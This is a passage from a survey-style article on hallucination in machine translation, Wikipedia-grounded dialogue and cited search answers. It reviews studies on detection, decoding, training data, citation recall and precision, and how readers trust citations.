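Low confidence was a better sign of hallucination than a poor score from COMET-QE, a program trained to estimate translation quality. COMET-QE could find ordinary errors but missed almost all the fully detached sentences. Counting repeated phrases produced no false positives but caught only 32 of the 86 oscillating outputs.

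The researchers then tried to repair 200 translations that the confidence test had flagged. They ran the model ten more times on each sentence, with random parts of the network switched off, and kept the version that COMET-QE scored highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. The annotators also counted incomplete translations as errors, so the gain could not have come from leaving things out. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. So the model could usually translate the sentence and had failed by chance, although fully detached outputs were the hardest to repair.

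### Languages with little training data

Translation models hallucinate much more often in languages with few existing translations to learn from. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied M2M-100, a family of models that translate between 100 languages. The largest model produced no detectable hallucinations when translating between English and well-resourced languages, but its average rate for languages with little data was 11.2%. The median was 2.2%, so a few language pairs account for much of the average. The smaller M2M-100 models hallucinated more when translating out of English than into it.

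Some of the errors could cause harm. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact matches for toxic hallucinations in the web data used to build the training set.

SMaLL100, a compact model trained on M2M-100's output, hallucinated in only 2.4% of translations for low-resource languages. It has a small decoder, the part that writes the translation, and relies more heavily on the source. It was also trained on equal amounts of data for every language pair. But its translations were not necessarily better, since a system can stay closer to the source and still translate it badly.

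When one system hallucinated, switching to another worked well if the second had been trained on different data. Larger M2M-100 models often failed to repair a smaller one's detached translations, probably because they had been trained on the same bad sentence pairs. ChatGPT and NLLB, another multilingual model, did considerably better.

Detection is also improving for such languages. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes a detector for Sinhala-to-English translations that scored 0.84 out of 1 at identifying unsupported words. Its score fell to 0.31 when each translation was paired with the wrong source, so it uses the source. But these scores come from artificial errors, and in the 2022 German–English study, a detector trained on artificial errors mostly flagged correct translations.

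### Subtracting what any source would produce

A detached sentence should be about as probable with any other source as with the right one. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, used this idea to change how a model picks its words. Like context-aware decoding, their method contrasts two predictions, but the second one uses a random sentence $X'$ as the source instead of no source. It looks for the translation that maximizes

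$$\sum_i \log\big(p(y_i \mid X, y_{<i}) - \lambda\, p(y_i \mid X', y_{<i})\big)$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\lambda$ is 0.7. Suppose a hallucinated word has probability 0.30 with either source, while the right word has 0.25 with the true source and 0.01 with the random one. Ordinary decoding prefers the hallucinated word. After the subtraction, it scores 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 and the right word 0.25 − 0.007 = 0.243. A grammatical word such as "the", with a probability of 0.90 in both cases, still scores 0.27, which is often enough to win. With $\lambda$ = 1 it would score zero, so too strong a contrast would damage the grammar.

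The researchers tested two multilingual models on 57 language directions, most of them with little data. They counted a translation as defective if it scored below 10 out of 100 on chrF2, which measures how much its short character strings overlap with those of the reference translation. For the smallest M2M-100 model, the share of defective translations fell from 7.3% to 2.4%. A second contrast, which penalizes words that would be likely in the wrong output language, reduced it to 1.2%. The average chrF2 score rose from 39.0 to 40.7.

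For English paired with French and German, which had no defective translations to fix, the average fell from 61.3 to 60.7. Sennrich and colleagues suggest adjusting the contrast for each language pair or turning it off where it isn't needed. Nobody rated fluency separately, so the small loss could be in wording, content or both.

### Training on a model's own hallucinations

Detecting and rewriting errors takes extra time with every translation. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, did this work once, before training. They had ALMA-7B-R, a translation model built on Llama 2, translate 27 million English news sentences into one of five languages each. A detector that compares meaning across languages flagged the worst translations. For each of these, the model wrote 40 alternatives,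 and a second program kept the one closest in meaning to the source. This gave about 16,600 pairs of a good translation $y_p$ and a hallucinated one $y_d$. Leaving out a weighting term, training then minimized

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_p \mid x)}{\pi(y_d \mid x)}\right) - \log \pi(y_p \mid x)$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first term favors the good translation over the hallucinated one, and the second makes the good translation more probable in itself. Both are necessary. With the first alone, hallucinations rose to 3.6%, nearly all of them in Russian. A likely reason is that the ratio can improve while both translations become less probable, leaving room for other bad outputs.

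| System | Hallucinations | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-7B-R | 0.127% | 81.8 |
| After training on the hallucination pairs | 0.005% | 80.8 |
| After adding pairs chosen for general quality | 0.005% | 81.6 |

COMET is an automatic score trained to predict human ratings. Training on the hallucination pairs alone lowered it by a full point, but adding ordinary examples of better and worse translations recovered most of that loss without bringing the hallucinations back. Hallucinations also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% in three languages absent from the new training pairs, though the quality score for French dropped by 0.7 points.

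The 96% reduction applies to extreme failures. When Tang and colleagues lowered the detector's threshold to include milder cases, the reduction was 75%, from 1.07% to 0.27%. They had also used the same detector to choose the training examples, which could exaggerate the improvement, although a separate count of repeated phrases confirmed it. They did not report omissions separately.

### Does accuracy cost fluency?

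None of these remedies had to make the writing much worse, because replacing "Take heed of your own souls" with "Look around you" costs no fluency at all. A trade-off appears when the choice is between two reasonable translations. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) measures accuracy by $p(x \mid y)$, how well one could recover the source $x$ from the translation $y$, and fluency by $p(y)$, how probable the translation is as a text in its own language. Bayes' rule connects them:

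$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x)$$

The last term is fixed for a given source, so if two translations are equally probable given that source, the more accurate one must be less fluent. In human ratings, accuracy and fluency are also negatively correlated among translations of the same sentence. Across a whole collection, they can still be positively correlated, because easy sentences get translations that are both accurate and fluent, and bad translations can be neither.

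Pushing accuracy further can therefore make the language less natural. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) describes a competition entry by Unbabel that had evidently been tuned to COMET. Human raters gave it high marks for adequacy, but its fluency suffered. *M²PO* (2025) reports that methods requiring closer word-by-word correspondence often lower overall quality scores. Standard tests may understate the drawbacks of literal translation, since *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most automatic measures favor adequacy over fluency.

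### Additions and omissions in current models

Large language models fail differently from older translation systems, sometimes treating the source as a message to answer. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) documents this in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that replied to the text, elaborated on it or continued it. Amplifying a single internal feature associated with starting a translation corrected these cases. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) describes subtler additions that are fluent and only slightly detached from the source, which makes them harder to distinguish from a translator's legitimate clarifications.

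*On the Systematic Challenges of Culturally Loaded Machine Translation* (2026) tested eight models on the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. Models that reason before answering were more likely to overtranslate, conveying more than the original does. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 8.1% of cases, compared with 2.7% for DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. Omissions stayed below 5.4% for every model.

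Omissions were more common than additions in *SiniticMTError* (2025), a collection of annotated translation errors. They made up 14.2% of the errors in Mandarin and 21.6% in Cantonese, while additions made up 2.3% and 6.8%. Only one system translated in each direction, so other systems might produce a different balance.

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) reports that language models tend to leave out significant content when a document exceeds about 4,000 tokens, and that language models used as judges sometimes fail to penalize the omissions. One remedy, used in *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025), is to match the translation to the source sentence by sentence and apply a fixed penalty to any sentence without a counterpart, whether it is missing from the translation or added to it.

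The most recent models in these tests made very different numbers of major errors. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) audited translations of Buddhist texts from Pali by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. It concentrated on the translations that differed most from the others, so its counts are not error rates. The most common major error was omission or truncation, and 48 of the 52 cases were Grok's. Grok also made 13 major errors involving additions, while GPT-5.5 made nine major errors in total.

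## Conversation grounded in Wikipedia

A translation should contain everything in its source, but a conversational reply should use only part of an encyclopedia article. Good conversation also includes opinions, questions and small talk, which no article supports. Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) built the standard dataset for studying this problem, *Wizard of Wikipedia*. They paired crowd workers to chat about one of 1,365 topics, such as Gouda cheese or bowling. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. The other, the wizard, saw passages that a search program had retrieved from Wikipedia, picked the most relevant sentence and wrote a reply based on it. The researchers told wizards not to parrot the passage and to make its content fun if they could. Developers use the resulting 22,311 conversations to train programs to take the wizard's place.

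In this section, a hallucination is anything in a reply that the passage does not support, including opinions and personal stories, except where a study uses the word differently.

People rated conversations about topics from the training data 4.13 out of 5 when they chatted with a human wizard and 2.92 when they chatted with a model that wrote replies from a retrieved sentence. The model's replies had more word overlap with the topic's Wikipedia page, scoring 30.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 11.1 for the humans. Another model, which chose its replies from those that human wizards had already written, was rated 3.43. Some of its appeal may have come from personal details in those replies, as when it claimed to own a Kindle but prefer paper books. These early models also wrote clumsily, so copying is not the only possible reason for the gap in ratings.

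### How often people go beyond the passage

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (2022), Dziri, Milton and colleagues had two linguists compare 200 human replies from the dataset with their passages. The linguists used categories from *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021). A reply could be fully supported, partly hallucinated, fully hallucinated or generic, like "Sounds good". A supported reply that ignored or misled the other speaker counted as uncooperative.

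They found unsupported content in 62% of the human replies. Crowd workers judged a larger sample of 4,000 and found it in 74.4%. Two similar datasets, CMU-DoG (about films) and TopicalChat, had rates of 66.5% and 63.9%. As with the BBC summaries, a model trained on these examples learns to add things that aren't in its source. In these conversations, though, about half of the hallucinations were people talking about their own opinions, feelings and experiences.

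The linguists then judged 200 replies from each of three models trained on the conversations. One was DoHA, which is based on BART and processes the passage and the conversation separately. Another was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with control codes meant to make its replies faithful.

| Writer | Fully hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Supported but uncooperative | Supported and cooperative |
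|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 8.5% | 24.1% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 7.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-2 with control codes | 31.0% | 5.0% | 42.0% | 19.5% |

The remaining replies were generic. Plain GPT-2 hallucinated in 81.2% of its replies, 19 points more than the human wizards, and the increase was about 15 points on each of the other two datasets. When they hallucinated, the wizards usually mixed something personal with something from the passage, while GPT-2 mostly ignored the passage. DoHA's increase of 6.5 points could be due to chance because the samples were small. The amplification also depends on the human baseline, since GPT-2 is only 7 points above the crowd workers' 74.4%. Dziri and colleagues suggested several causes, including random sampling of words and the mismatch between training and use, but did not test them.

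### Four replies to one remark

Suppose a passage reads "Visitors can climb the 214 steps of the Marrow Point lighthouse on Sundays." The lighthouse is invented. The other speaker has just mentioned spending the weekend at Marrow Point and loving a good climb. Here are four possible replies, with their coverage and density:

| Reply | Kind | Supported? | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
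| Visitors can climb the 214 steps of the Marrow Point lighthouse on Sundays. | Recitation | Yes | 1.00 | 13.0 |
| I climbed it last summer and the view took my breath away! | Anecdote | No | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| People can climb that lighthouse. | Faithful but empty | Yes | 0.60 | 1.0 |
| You can go up on Sunday. Do 214 steps sound like a good climb? | Faithful and engaging | Yes | 0.36 | 0.5 |

A score based on the share of supported facts gives full marks to every reply except the anecdote. Density identifies the recitation but barely separates the empty reply from the engaging one. Counting supported facts separates those two a little better, because the engaging reply includes the day and the number of steps. None of these measures rewards noticing the other speaker's love of climbing or asking a question. The anecdote might well be the most enjoyable of the four replies, but a chatbot's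 claim to have climbed would be false.

### Asking for objective replies

The control codes come from Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*. They wanted to keep all the training conversations without teaching the model to imitate their unsupported remarks. A program labels every human reply in the training data in three ways:

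- whether it uses first-person words such as "I" (44% do);
- whether the share of its words found in the passage is in the top, middle or bottom third of all replies;
- whether an entailment classifier judges that the passage entails it (23% pass).

These labels $c$ precede the passage $e$ and the conversation $x$, and training maximizes $\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid c, e, x, y_{<i})$ for the human reply $y$. The model learns what replies with each label look like. When the model generates replies, the developer always supplies the labels for no first person, high overlap and entailment.

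The second label is a direct instruction to copy from the passage. With T5, the share of a reply's words that came from the passage rose from 64% to 84%. Of the four lighthouse replies, the recitation fits the three labels best. The engaging reply has an overlap of 36%, below even the human wizards' average of 43%.

Three raters gave 100 replies from each system scores out of 5, but did not rate engagement. The codes raised T5's faithfulness from 3.66 to 4.64 and its objectivity from 2.82 to 4.53, while fluency stayed at 5.00. Relevance to the conversation fell from 4.84 to 4.66. When the model also had up to ten tries to produce a reply that passed all three tests, relevance recovered to 4.82 and faithfulness was 4.42.

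The examples show problems that don't appear in the averages. When someone mentioned being too unbalanced even for a bicycle, GPT-2 with the codes recited a fact about unicycles and mountain biking. Another person asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill named after him. The passage credits Michael Boehm, but the model replied "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois", which is wrong even though most of the words come from the passage.

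The linguists' table above suggests a larger drawback. Compared with plain GPT-2, the codes cut hallucination by 45 points, but supported and cooperative replies rose by only 8 points, while uncooperative replies rose by 38. Most of those uncooperative replies copied large parts of the passage. Dziri and colleagues had to rebuild the system because its code was not public, and they used GPT-2, whereas the human ratings of relevance were for T5. Their version may therefore be worse than the original.

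### Looking things up

The control codes depend on someone having already found the right passage. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) had the system search all of Wikipedia itself. They define hallucination as factual error, which excludes unsupported but harmless opinions.

A retriever turns the conversation $x$ and every passage into lists of numbers and keeps the passages $z$ whose numbers match the conversation's best, usually five. It also gives each a probability $p(z \mid x)$. In one design, RAG-Token, the model predicts each word once per passage and averages the predictions:

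$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\; p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

RAG-Sequence instead applies each passage to a whole reply. FiD-RAG encodes the passages separately but uses all of them together to generate the reply. RAG-Turn retrieves passages for separate parts of the conversation, and the version in the table drafts a reply for each part and then picks one.

| System | Passages | Replies with a factual error | Engaging replies |
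|---|---|---|---|
| BART, from memory | 0 | 68.2% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |
| RAG-Turn | 5 | 21.0% | 85.0% |

Shuster and colleagues conclude that factuality does not seem to sacrifice conversational ability, and the results for RAG-Turn support this: it cut errors by more than two thirds and lost almost no engagement. But the two systems with the fewest errors were 7.5 and 14.3 points less engaging than BART. With 100 replies per system, the smaller difference could be chance, though the larger one probably isn't. Across all eight retrieval systems, error rate and engagement had a correlation of about 0.66, so the more accurate systems tended to be less engaging. Eight systems are too few to be sure of this, and the raters were researchers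 from the same laboratory.

The replies made about as much sense with retrieval as without it. Raters found 81.8% of BART's replies consistent with the conversation and with themselves, compared with 75% to 90% for the retrieval systems. Copying is harder to assess because word overlap was measured only against the passage that the human wizard had used. On a scale from 0 to 100, that overlap rose from 17.7 for BART to 26.0 for RAG-Token, still below the wizards' own 35.9, but RAG-Token may also have copied from other passages it retrieved. The researchers blame the lost engagement on some models relying too heavily on retrieved text.

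### Rewriting the conversations

*FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) addresses hallucination by correcting the training data. Crowd workers went through 5,649 of the Wikipedia conversations and edited 84.7% of the wizards' replies. They replaced unsupported content with material from the passage, in their own words, and automatic checks kept them from copying stretches of the passage. The wizard had to speak as a bot. If the passage did not answer a question, the wizard had to admit not knowing and offer something relevant from the passage. Workers also edited 28.1% of the other speaker's turns so that the conversations still made sense.

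In one conversation, a person who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally claims to love surfing. In the edited reply, it explains that a virtual bot can't surf, sympathizes about the sharks and describes how surfers ride a wave toward the shore.

In a sample of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% of the originals. Coverage stayed about the same and density fell, so the edited replies copied shorter stretches of the source text.

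The researchers trained T5 on both versions of the conversations. Three raters judged 200 replies per system and scored the faithful ones from 1 to 4 on three qualities.

| Conversations used for training | Hallucinated | Cooperative | Abstractive | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.72 |
| Original, with loss truncation | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| FaithDial | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.43 | 2.33 |
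| FaithDial, with control codes | 20.8% | 2.55 | 1.42 | 2.10 |
| FaithDial, with contrastive training | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.92 | 2.60 |

Rewriting the replies worked much better than loss truncation, which skips the training examples that the model finds hardest to predict. Control codes again made the replies less cooperative and closer to the passage's wording. Contrastive training did best on every measure. It adds a second goal, which is to minimize

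$$-\log \frac{e^{\,c \cdot r^{+}}}{\sum_{r} e^{\,c \cdot r}}$$

Here $c$ is a list of numbers representing the conversation and passage, $r^{+}$ represents the faithful reply, and the sum runs over that reply and several unfaithful ones. The product $c \cdot r$ is large when the two lists match, so training raises it for the faithful reply relative to the unfaithful ones. The original wizards wrote some of the unfaithful replies, and the researchers made others by changing names or verbs in the passage. Word overlap with the passage also fell, from 61.7 for T5 trained on the original conversations to 55.8 with contrastive training on FaithDial, so copying cannot explain the gain.

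These are the best ratings available on whether faithful conversation has to be dull, but the raters scored engagement only for replies they had already judged faithful. The 1.72 for the model trained on the original conversations therefore excludes its anecdotes, which may have been its liveliest replies. The ratings show that better training data can make faithful replies more engaging, but not that a faithful reply is as engaging as a good made-up story. Shuster and colleagues' raters scored engagement for both correct and incorrect replies, and they rated the model with the most errors slightly more engaging than the others.

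Results on other datasets were mixed. Dziri and colleagues compared T5 trained on FaithDial with T5 trained on each dataset's own conversations. On TopicalChat, hallucination fell from 71.4% to 41.0%, but so did engagement, from 2.56 to 2.20. On CMU-DoG, hallucination fell from 68.4% to 48.4%. Dziri and colleagues describe a loss of engagement on CMU-DoG, but their table shows a rise from 1.57 to 2.14. Cooperativeness fell slightly on both datasets.

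Automatic scoring understated how often the contrastive model hallucinated. A classifier trained on FaithDial flagged 1.4% of its replies, whereas people found hallucinations in 19.9%.

### Does an opinion need a source?

In all the FaithDial figures, an unsupported opinion counts as a hallucination. Rashkin and colleagues also exclude invented personal traits, such as a love of dogs, because their system is meant to inform people. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, instead consider it mostly irrelevant whether opinions and chit-chat are consistent with a source. Their automatic check uses generated questions, as QAGS does, but discards those about "I" or "you". It might discard every question about the lighthouse anecdote. It would then fall back on an entailment classifier and give the anecdote 0.5 out of 1, because the passage neither supports nor contradicts it. FaithDial's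 evaluation uses this check, even though its annotators counted such remarks as faults.

Other papers also limit what needs checking. *DialFact* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2021) first separates replies that contain verifiable facts from those that do not. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework designed for output about the external world. This choice can greatly affect the reported rates. If personal remarks were the only fault in half of the wizards' hallucinated replies, excusing those remarks would cut the rate from 62% to about 31%.

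Gros, Li and Yu (2022), in *Robots-Dont-Cry*, asked instead whether a machine could truthfully make a given remark. They collected ratings of about 900 short exchanges from nine sources. In some sources that developers commonly use for training, people judged 20% to 30% of the remarks, such as "that movie made me cry", to be impossible for a machine.

This test handles first-person remarks better than asking whether the passage supports them. "I climbed it last summer" is false when a chatbot writes it, and a listener might take it as a real recommendation. FaithDial's reply about being a virtual bot is true, although a passage about surfing cannot support it. The paper's formal definition requires the passage to entail the whole reply, so this one would be a hallucination, but the paper's instructions call for such admissions, and for sympathy when the other speaker mentions something very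 unfortunate. Questions and greetings are neither true nor false, so it makes little sense to call them unsupported. Opinions are harder to judge. "The view is worth the climb" might be fair if the passage reports that visitors love the view, but otherwise a chatbot has no basis for it.

*VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) splits each reply into separate claims and labels each one as verified, contradicted, lacking evidence, an abstention or out of scope, which mainly covers opinions and personal experiences. Three annotators applied the labels to 888 claims from 140 conversations in four older datasets, including FaithDial. About 47% of the claims were verified, 24% were factual but lacked evidence, and 26% were out of scope. These shares are only a rough guide, because the researchers deliberately included extra conversations with abstentions and contradictions.

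The annotators treated opinions separately but were still stricter than the datasets' original annotators. They disagreed with the original labels on 26.4% of replies, mostly because they found unverifiable content that the earlier annotators had accepted. Of the 52 replies they newly marked as unverifiable, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted facts and 18 contained subjective or uncertain statements.

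Lewis and colleagues also automated the procedure with eight language models, including GPT-5. The program stores out-of-scope claims as well as verified ones, so it can detect when a speaker names one favorite painter and later another. This matters for current models, whose errors can build up over several turns. But the eight models were used only to judge replies, which came from people and from older systems such as GPT-2 and T5. No one seems to have tested yet how engaging people find a current model's replies when it has to stay within a passage.

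## Answers with citations, from quotation to free writing

Search assistants attach citations so that readers can check the answers. Checking takes longer when an answer departs from its source's wording. In this section, a hallucination is a statement that the cited sources do not support, even if it is true.

Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured both sides of this trade-off. They first surveyed 200 people. Respondents who had used both search engines and chatbots tended to prefer search engines for high-stakes questions, partly because they could see where the information came from, but liked chatbots for convenience and personalized answers. The researchers then tested several compromises between search results and a chatbot's unsourced prose.

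### Five ways to answer from a source

Worledge and colleagues define five "operating points" by how a sentence $u$ in the answer relates to the quotes $Q$ it cites. Suppose someone asks whether the toy museum in Oslo will be open in August, and the only source is the invented article used earlier. The table omits the citation markers.

| Operating point | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | $u$ is a passage from the source | The toy museum in Oslo will close in May for repairs. Inspectors found water damage in two of its six galleries, and fixing it will take nine months. |
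| Quoted | Exact quotes, with a few linking words | "The toy museum in Oslo will close in May for repairs", and "fixing it will take nine months". |
| Paraphrased | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | The Oslo toy museum is shutting in May for repair work that will last nine months. |
| Entailed | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | No, it will be closed for repairs. |
| Abstractive | $Q$ supports only the cited claims, if there are any | No, it will be closed for repairs, but the city's other museums will be open. |

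The double arrow means the quotes and the sentence entail each other, so a paraphrase neither adds nor drops information. An entailed answer may drop details and draw conclusions. Only the last kind may add claims without a source. Its extreme case is an ordinary chatbot answer with no citations. "Free writing" is a clearer name for the last kind here, since paraphrased and entailed answers also use new words.

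### What each step costs

The 480 test questions were of four kinds: real Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several sources, and health questions. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from relevant passages, then rewrote it as a paraphrased, an entailed and a free answer, so all the versions started from the same evidence. Two other systems could cite sources they had not used in writing: GPT-4 with a Google tool that finds citations for a finished answer, and Google's Gemini chatbot as of August and September 2024.

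Thirty-one crowd workers rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3, with the citation markers removed. They then judged whether the cited sources supported everything in each sentence, while a timer ran.

| Answer | Average words | Sentences fully supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Source passages | 236 | not counted |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% |
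| Free rewriting | 38 | 76% |
| GPT-4, cited afterwards | 34 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 15% |

The percentages for the four quote-based versions are calculated from the paper's failure counts. Usefulness generally rose as answers moved away from quotation. Worledge and colleagues report an increase of over 200% from the source passages to GPT-4 with citations added later. An average on a scale from 1 to 3 can't rise by more than 200%, so they presumably rescaled the ratings, which makes the percentage hard to interpret.

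Their analysis of failures is more informative. Of 554 sampled quoted answers, 144 fell short of the top rating for usefulness. Across the study, when a quoted answer fell short, the paraphrased version got the top rating 65% of the time and the entailed version 90%. The faults varied with the type of question. Most of the weak answers for third-graders kept unsuitable wording, such as "bicameral" in an explanation of how the Episcopal Church works. When GPT-4 was asked whether two films had directors from the same country, it gave quotations showing that one director was Argentine and the other British but never concluded "no". Most of the weak answers to health questions were too long.

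Support fell by only five points from quoted to entailed answers. It fell much more with free writing, and most when citations were found after the answer was written. Entailed answers were about as useful as Gemini's and had far more support. Unlike the control curve for headlines, these results compare rewrites of the same material. They suggest that a system can condense its evidence and draw conclusions from it without losing much support.

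A system that writes from chosen passages may give no answer when its search fails. On 300 questions that needed a web search, the versions based on quotes gave no answer to 44, compared with 4 for GPT-4 with citations added afterward and 13 for Gemini. When the researchers supplied good sources, the versions based on quotes answered all 300 questions, while GPT-4 declined 28 and Gemini declined 42.

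Checking became slower at every step away from quotation. A paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer to check than a quoted one, and a GPT-4 sentence with citations added afterward took up to three times as long. The pattern also held among sentences that turned out to be supported, so the extra time wasn't only spent looking for missing evidence. Checking a whole entailed answer took about as long as checking a whole quoted one, or longer, even though entailed answers contain far fewer sentences and take less time to read.

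### Search assistants in 2023 and 2026

Four commercial systems showed a similar conflict in an early audit. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, put 1,450 questions to each system and had 34 people judge the answers. They defined two measures:

$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\text{statements fully supported by their citations}}{\text{all statements about the world}}$$

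$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{joint}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of citations and $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number that fully support their statement. $T_{\text{joint}}$ is the number that support part of their statement, in cases where the statement's citations fully support it together but none does alone. The last column of the table above shows recall. A system could raise its recall by citing the whole web for every sentence, but its precision would fall sharply.

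| System, early 2023 | Recall | Precision | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |

Average recall was 51.5% and average precision 74.5%. The correlation between precision and usefulness was −0.96, but this is based on only four systems, whose usefulness ratings differ by at most 0.28 points. In the same table, the correlation between recall and usefulness is only about −0.5. Liu and colleagues suspected that copying caused the negative correlations, because the systems whose sentences were closest to their sources also had higher precision.

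Two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results and the most widely seen system of this kind, give very different figures. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April and split the resulting 7,583 overviews into 98,020 short claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these claims did not appear in the pages, while 2.7% of all claims contradicted a cited page. The true rate may be lower, since the researchers did not read cited social media posts and some weather pages had changed before they saved them. If the unread posts supported every disputed claim they might have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

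Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, tried 3,611 health questions in September. They estimated that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

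The subject alone can't explain the gap, because health was the best-supported topic in the earlier audit, at 94.8%. But that audit had only 74 health overviews, from popular searches, whereas Agnoli and colleagues used long questions written to test medical chatbots. The audits also measured support differently. Xu and colleagues compared each small claim with every page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues used a stricter program to compare whole statements with the pages cited for them, then corrected its results against human judgments.

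A further 20.8% of all statements in the health overviews were factual but had no citation. Citation recall counts these as unsupported, which brings it to about 40%. The questions and judges differ too much from those used in 2023 for this figure to show a decline, but readers of health overviews still can't rely on a citation to support the sentence it follows.

Assistants that write long research reports have similar trouble. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across the systems it audited. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that searching more deeply made the reports less accurate, while surface measures of citation quality stayed stable.

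### Does quotation guarantee support?

Quotation nearly guarantees support in a narrow sense. Worledge and colleagues reviewed 1,383 citations in quoted answers and found only three that supported no part of their sentence, all because a quote was out of context. One answer quoted a statement that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one, but the source was a quiz that asked students which of several statements were correct. Of 998 citations in entailed answers, 23 failed, mostly because the sentence was more specific than its source.

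A supported quote can still be useless. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution. For a question about who plays Jack's mother in the sitcom *30 Rock*, the quoted answer was that "she" had the role from 2007 to 2012. It left out Elaine Stritch's name, although the name was in the passages.

Quotation also doesn't protect a reader from a bad source. Worledge and colleagues assumed that their sources were trustworthy, and an exact quote from a mistaken page passes every test they ran. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against criteria written by physicians, and the correlation between these scores and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews with no citations scored as well as those with them. Much of the score depended on including what a physician would expect,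 and an overview can leave out advice even when all its statements are supported.

Attaching a quote to a sentence in the model's own words is weaker still, because the quote may support only part of the sentence. For example, a quote that gives only the month of closure does not fully support "The museum will close in May for nine months." In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer 222 questions from four medical guidelines, with an exact quote for each claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied one for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Almost all the other quotes supported part of the claim.

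Most of the missing evidence was in the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotes in the sections each model had read, the fully supported share rose to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 92.7% for GPT-5.4. A language model judged the support in each case, though the researchers checked its judgments against people's.

### Do readers like free writing only because they miss the errors?

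Readers miss many problems with citations. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people clicked on about 12% of ChatGPT's references, the highest rate of any system, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that adding citations raised trust even when the citations were random, and that people who checked them trusted the answers less.

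*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in about 12,000 votes between competing search assistants. For a sample of the conversations, it also checked whether citations supported the claims they were attached to. In a model that predicted the votes, supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so people favored answers with either kind almost equally. This is a correlation, and people may have preferred answers with many citations for other reasons.

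Readers may be more careful when they have expertise or a different task. In *SciArena* (2025), people judging answers about scientific literature clearly preferred citations that supported the text. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges of research answers penalized mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list.

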